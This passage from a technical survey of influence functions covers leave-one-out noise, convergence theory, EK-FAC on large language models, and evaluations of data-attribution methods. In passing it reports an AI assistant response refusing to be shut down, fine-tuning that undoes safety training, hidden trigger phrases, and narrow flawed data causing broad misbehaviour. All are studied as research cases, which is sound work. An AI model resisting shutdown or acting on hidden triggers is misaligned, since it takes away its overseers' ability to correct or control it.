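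### Is leave-one-out retraining broken or noisy?

Influence estimates have often shown near-zero correlation with the results of leave-one-out retraining, including in some of the tests that led to the claim that influence functions are fragile. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this to too few retraining runs. In their own test, predictions had almost no correlation with retraining results for individual runs, but the two were clearly correlated when averaged over many seeds.

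In the invented example, single-example effects have a standard deviation of 0.0001 and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the noise variance is 10,000 times the signal variance. Even a perfect estimator of the mean effects would then have an expected correlation with the measured effects of about 0.01 using one retraining run per example, 0.71 using 10,000 runs and 0.95 using 100,000. A low correlation based on a few runs is therefore very weak evidence against an estimator.

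It isn't evidence for the estimator either, and noise can't account for every earlier failure. Unfinished training, for instance, moves the parameters in a consistent direction, so averaging over seeds would not remove its effect. The test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues used unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final model through the recorded training steps, so extending the conclusion to influence functions requires a reason to expect the two methods to agree.

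### When unrolled differentiation becomes an influence function

Their main theorem gives such a reason. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the weight removed from $z_k$. For SGD, it follows the recursion behind the product formula:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{N\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_{t,k}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_t),$$

where $\delta_{t,k}$ is 1 if the minibatch at step $t$ contains $z_k$ and 0 otherwise. (The published version omits the factor $N$, which puts $r_t$ on the same scale as the influence function.) Since $z_k$ appears in a minibatch with probability $B/N$, the average change per unit of learning rate is

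$$-H(\theta_t)\,r_t+\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta_t).$$

Along any one direction in parameter space, $r_t$ depends on the curvature $m$ and the example's gradient $g$ in that direction. If $m$ is positive, $r_t$ approaches $g/m$, where the two terms cancel, which is the influence function's estimate. If $m$ is zero and $g$ is not, $r_t$ grows without limit. If both are zero, $r_t$ keeps the value it gained earlier in training.

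The theorem extends this reasoning to SGD on non-convex losses. Under the assumptions below, and for runs that approach local minima, the pair $(\theta_t,r_t)$ converges with probability 1 to the set of pairs

$$\big(\theta^*,\;H(\theta^*)^{+}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^*)+v\big),\qquad H(\theta^*)\,v=0,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. The pseudoinverse $H^{+}$ inverts the curvature in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones. In words, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component $v$ in the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. For generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, $v$ is zero if $r_t$ starts at zero.

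Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with a network trained on the Concrete dataset. Late in training, the correlation between the changes predicted by the two methods reached about 90%, and it was higher for smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so leaving out $v$ hardly affected the predictions. This supports the theorem on a small regression task, but the test compares the two methods only with each other, and both could mispredict the results of retraining.

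### Which assumptions real training meets

The theorem doesn't require convexity or a unique minimum, so it is much more relevant to neural networks than the classical derivation. But its other conditions describe an idealized form of training.

The theorem requires the learning rates to add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate proportional to $1/t$ satisfies this, but a constant rate doesn't, because the noise from minibatches never dies away. Developers often lower the learning rate towards zero over a fixed number of steps, so the rates have a finite sum and training may stop far from a minimum. The theorem covers plain SGD but not AdamW, and it assumes independent minibatches at every step, whereas most training code shuffles the data and then works through it.

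Both the parameters and the derivative $r_t$ must stay bounded. A classifier that gets every training example right can often keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its outputs larger, so without weight decay the loss may have no minimum at finite parameter values. The derivative can also fail to stay bounded in practice, as when it overflowed in the arithmetic models.

The result explicitly assumes that training converges to a local minimum, since $r_t$ would be expected to diverge near a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction. It also assumes that continuous-time gradient descent approaches the minima fast enough from any nearby starting point. Training of large language models generally stops well before this limit applies.

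The nonzero curvatures must stay above some fixed positive value across the whole set of minima. The loss $a^2b^2/2$, with parameters $a$ and $b$, violates this condition. Its minima are the points on the two axes, and the curvature across each axis falls to zero near the origin. Losses of this form arise when a model multiplies weights from different layers, as neural networks do.

Even when the condition holds, the derivative converges slowly in directions of small curvature, as the comparison of SOURCE with an undamped influence function showed. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't show whether a particular run was long enough.

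Two of the theorem's conditions are easier to defend. Networks with smooth activations can meet the smoothness requirement, at least in the region that training explores, though networks with rectified linear units don't. The theorem also requires that the removed example has no gradient along flat directions at a minimum. This holds for any direction that is flat because a symmetry of the network leaves every example's loss unchanged.

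### Runs that switch between minima

The theorem describes how each run responds to a tiny change in weight. The distribution of models can also change because some runs end in a different minimum, and neither derivative includes this effect.

In the earlier loss with two minima, such switches made the average effect of removal three times the influence estimate. Unrolled differentiation gives the same estimate once training has converged. A larger ensemble doesn't help either, because every member's estimate leaves out the switches.

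In a large network, the importance of switching between minima depends on whether it has a consistent effect. If the network has many minima that give similar predictions on average, switching may mostly add noise that cancels over seeds. But if removing an example makes training more likely to reach minima with a particular behaviour, averaging over more runs will not remove the error.

The second theoretical result in the same paper replaces SGD with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability density of the parameters is proportional to $e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$. A large $\beta$ concentrates the distribution near the lowest values of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\beta$ and for a small change in an example's weight, influence functions give the best smooth shift of the original distribution towards the new one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler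 divergence. This result has a related limitation, because they assume that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. The assumption rules out the two-minimum example, where the tilt makes one minimum lower than the other.

For a Boltzmann distribution, one can also calculate the change in the mean directly. If $\epsilon$ is the weight removed from $z_k$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb E[m(\theta)]\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(m(\theta),\ell(z_k,\theta)\big).$$

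This formula needs no inverse Hessian, and it includes shifts of probability between minima if the samples cover all of them. Near a single sharply curved minimum, it reduces to the influence function. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues also average over a distribution of parameters instead of using a single set, partly because the Hessian of a large network is singular. However, their version samples only around one trained model, so it can't be used to estimate how often a new run would end up somewhere else.

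## Evidence from language models

Most of the experiments so far used networks small enough to retrain many times. Retraining a large language model once per example is infeasible. One corpus that Sindlinger and colleagues used has 146 million sentences, so exact leave-one-out scores would require 146 million more training runs. Even then, random variation between runs would hide most of the effects.

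Developers usually train a language model on each document once and stop before it reaches a minimum. An influence estimate for the model can therefore combine errors from curvature, data order and unfinished training, and there is no simple way to separate them.

### Three substitutes for leave-one-out retraining

| Test | What researchers compare | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
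| Agreement with the PBRF | Estimates and the solution of the modified objective | Whether the PBRF resembles retraining |
| Group removal | Models retrained without high-ranked examples and without other examples | Whether the scores of single examples are accurate |
| Relevance | High-ranked examples and the ones people expect to matter | Whether those examples affected the model |

Comparing influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) isolates linearization and solver errors, because the PBRF already accounts for damping and unfinished training. Comparing them with the results of retraining without a group of examples includes every source of error, so a failure can't be traced to a particular one. A relevance test involves no counterfactual, so a text search that ignores the model can pass it. Even an exact estimator can fail the test if the model learned from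 examples that nobody expected to matter.

### EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest models with influence estimates were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. LiSSA has to run again for every query, often for thousands of iterations, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC decomposes its curvature matrices once, after which each query takes only a few matrix multiplications.

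The remaining obstacle was computing a gradient for every candidate training sequence. Grosse and colleagues either reused each gradient for dozens of queries or first narrowed the candidates to sequences that shared words with the query. They used only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only a fraction of the training data, though usually at least 10 million sequences.

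"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than with leave-one-out retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which, the paper argues, is not a close match to what influence functions approximate. For small regression and image networks, it optimized the PBRF to convergence. For a language model with 810 million parameters, it approximated the PBRF with many optimizer steps and tested five queries. In both cases, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than gradient similarity.

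This is good evidence that EK-FAC was an adequate solver on models of up to 810 million parameters. There was no such test for the 52-billion-parameter model, which is 64 times the size of the largest model tested. Grosse and colleagues did not settle how well the PBRF reflects actual training, and they expected their estimates to miss strongly nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits inside a model.

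The conclusions about the largest model therefore come mainly from reading the top-ranked sequences. One query was a response in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequences included a story about a spaceship's computer that pleads with the crew to stay. An estimator that produced only noise would be unlikely to find such matches, but a match in theme doesn't show that removing the story would change the response.

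Grosse and colleagues also excluded sequences whose estimated influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because many of these sequences looked irrelevant. They did not determine whether such scores were errors or real effects. Excluding these sequences makes the remaining list look more convincing but may also hide the estimator's mistakes.

The influence scores suggest that single sequences matter little. A score of 1 would multiply the probability of a response by about 2.7, and no sequence reached that level for any of the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many sequences together.

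### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled relevance test with their pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained on the full corpus and the other on a corpus filtered to remove a particular grammatical feature or fact. They tested the estimators only on items that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, with a separate Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens for facts. The models had 125 million or 356 million parameters and made one pass through the data. Each grammatical item asked whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one:

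- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **"There" with quantifiers:** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Question words:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

For each fact, such as the capital of Poland, the model had to rank the correct answer first in three phrasings. The researchers used only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The table shows how filtering changed the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens and on Wikipedia.

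| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Items right only before filtering | Items right only after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, 5.6-billion-token corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
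| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The researchers compared K-FAC, gradient similarity and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the outer products of compressed gradients. They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The next table gives the average share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

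| Property | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |
| Negative polarity items | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Question words | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |

TrackStar did best on facts, scoring 35% on the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. The baseline was BM25, a text-search method that scores sentences by the words they share with the query. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, which is unsurprising because the researchers had identified those sentences by their words. It matched K-FAC on question words and did worse than the best estimator on everything else.

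These percentages depend on details of the test. Scoring sentences by average log-probability per token instead of total log-probability changed which items qualified. This raised K-FAC's result for reflexives from 30% to 46% and lowered its result for negative polarity items, of which only eight remained, from 51% to 28%. The labels were also imperfect, so even an ideal estimator could score well below 100%. In a manual check of the question-word filter, 38% of the sentences it selected lacked the property, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it.

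### Why low recovery need not be linearization error

A model can learn a property from sentences that don't contain it. Many of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highest had a related feature. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". For reflexives, recovery was higher in models trained on less data, perhaps because models trained on more data learned from more varied evidence.

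Redundancy can also cause an exact ranking to have low recovery. If thousands of sentences teach the same rule, removing one changes very little, as with the ten identical copies in the regression example. A rarer sentence that supports the rule indirectly could have a larger leave-one-out effect and so rank higher.

For facts, the definition of a hit may miss relevant sentences. For less common entities, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned either entity in a fact, but counted only sentences that mentioned both as hits. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one entity, and some of these may have been among the removed sentences that taught the model the fact.

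Fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date, made up 22%, overlapping with the single mentions. The researchers attribute these to their decision to scale every gradient to the same length, which gives one name more weight in a very short text. This could be a real scoring error, but it is unrelated to linearization.

Random variation may also have contributed. Filtering should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, but 158 Wikipedia facts went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove competing answers. If Warsaw disappears from the corpus, for instance, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one pair of models per setting and shuffled the data separately for each model. If chance changes were equally common in both directions, they could account for more than half of the 261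 facts lost on Wikipedia. An estimator could not be expected to trace those facts to the removed sentences. The three settings with the largest share of reversals also had the lowest recovery, which fits this explanation.

Two sets of scores can also do almost equally well on a relevance test while disagreeing strongly about individual sentences. In a check with 16 items per property, the researchers compared three ways of applying K-FAC or EK-FAC. Across sentences that had the property, scores from the query-sharing method of Grosse and colleagues had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the other two, yet the method's recovery was at most 6 percentage points below the best.

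For reflexives and question words, recovery was also only slightly higher on items the model had learned from the removed sentences than on items it had not learned. Much of this recovery may reflect similarity between sentences, regardless of what the model learned from them.

### Retraining without indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether sentences that lack a grammatical construction matter for learning it. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then used EK-FAC to rank every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. For 14 of them, under 19% of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences contained the construction itself, and for the other, 34% did.

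They then excluded from the ranking all sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences from the training data, and retrained from scratch. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. Each retrained model had the same initialization and data order as the original.

Removing the high-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on new test items more than removing the control group did, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 selected lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing its own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

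For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 random sentences that contained the construction. This again did less damage than removing the highest-ranked indirect sentences, which did not contain it. The comparison is uneven because only the indirect sentences were chosen by rank, but it still shows that a relevance test can count sentences as errors when they matter a great deal to the model.

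However, a test on such a large group can succeed even if the individual scores are poor. Suppose the effects of single sentences add up and both scores and effects are normally distributed. If their correlation is only 0.01, the top 2.5% of 2.4 million sentences will have a total effect nearly six times the standard deviation of the totals for random groups of that size. The experiment is strong evidence that the rankings contain information, but we can learn little from it about how accurate they are.

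It can't test predicted sizes either, because Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient length to keep large gradients from dominating. They interpret the result as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than a prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

### The 2024 negative results and later tests

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. When 20 of 40 fine-tuning examples were harmful, influence functions ranked a harmful example first for 93% to 95% of harmful test responses from Llama 2. When 20 of 250 were harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1% and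 7%. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations, still ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time.

The results were similar when they looked for training examples of the same class or with the same hidden trigger phrase, although every method did well on arithmetic problems. But they assumed that the matching examples were the most influential and did not check this with leave-one-out retraining, which would have been practical for a dataset of 40 or 250 examples. As a partial check, they fine-tuned models on only the selected examples, and those chosen by representation similarity gave better results on two of three datasets.

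They proposed three causes for the failures:

- **Damping.** They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, its damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, so the scores reduce to gradient similarity. This is true only in directions where the damping is much larger than the curvature. Training gradients tend to lie in curved directions, so low rank alone is not enough. Still, their scores with LiSSA and with no Hessian gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the solver applied little curvature correction in practice.
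- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of influence functions was unstable over the course of fine-tuning, while that of representation similarity stayed high.
- **Parameter changes that don't reflect behaviour.** Harmful and harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data undid its safety training. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because their scores depend on the direction of the change relative to the test gradient as well as its size.

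Later tests don't support a general preference for representation similarity. When Yu and colleagues ran tests with invented facts on a 4-billion-parameter model, representation similarity did badly in every setting. Their test questions were worded differently from the documents, whereas the matching examples in the 2024 tests often resembled the query in topic or format.

Yu and colleagues also identified a cause of failure that the 2024 paper did not consider. If a model gives a training token probability $p$, the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. At $p=0.99$, it is 100 times smaller than the log-odds gradient. The document containing the token then gets a low score, even though the model may be confident because it learned the fact from that document. The perfectly fitted example in the two-parameter model had the same problem.

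Using log-odds gradients also improved retraining results on a separate fact-tracing benchmark by up to 4.9 times, with gains for TRAK, EK-FAC and gradient similarity. The choice of loss may therefore cause some failures that appear to come from poor curvature estimates.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that influence functions can help change the behaviour of models the size of those in the 2024 tests. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setting.

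Kowal and colleagues improved on influence functions by measuring influence on an internal direction that represents a trait, such as "evil", instead of on the loss for a particular response. A simple filter based on that direction, with no curvature estimate, often did about as well as influence functions. Since half of each dataset was flawed, a method could succeed by separating the two halves, even if it ranked the examples within each half inaccurately.

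Researchers have also begun to compare influence estimates for larger models with the effects of actually removing training data. *Bergson* (2026) reports a test with 400 retrained GPT-2 models that gave LDS values for EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC comparable to those in the original papers. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares estimates with trajectory-specific leave-one-out scores, as in the GPT-2 and Llama tests of AdamW-influence, and includes the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B. It reports Spearman correlations for 64 queries.

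| Estimator | Highest correlation on the other models | Correlation on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.37 |

These correlations show that the estimates partly predict the effects of removing data from a 7-billion-parameter model's training run, but with large errors. The removals follow one recorded run, whereas EK-FAC and TrackStar ignore the order of the data, so a better curvature estimate could eliminate only part of the disagreement.
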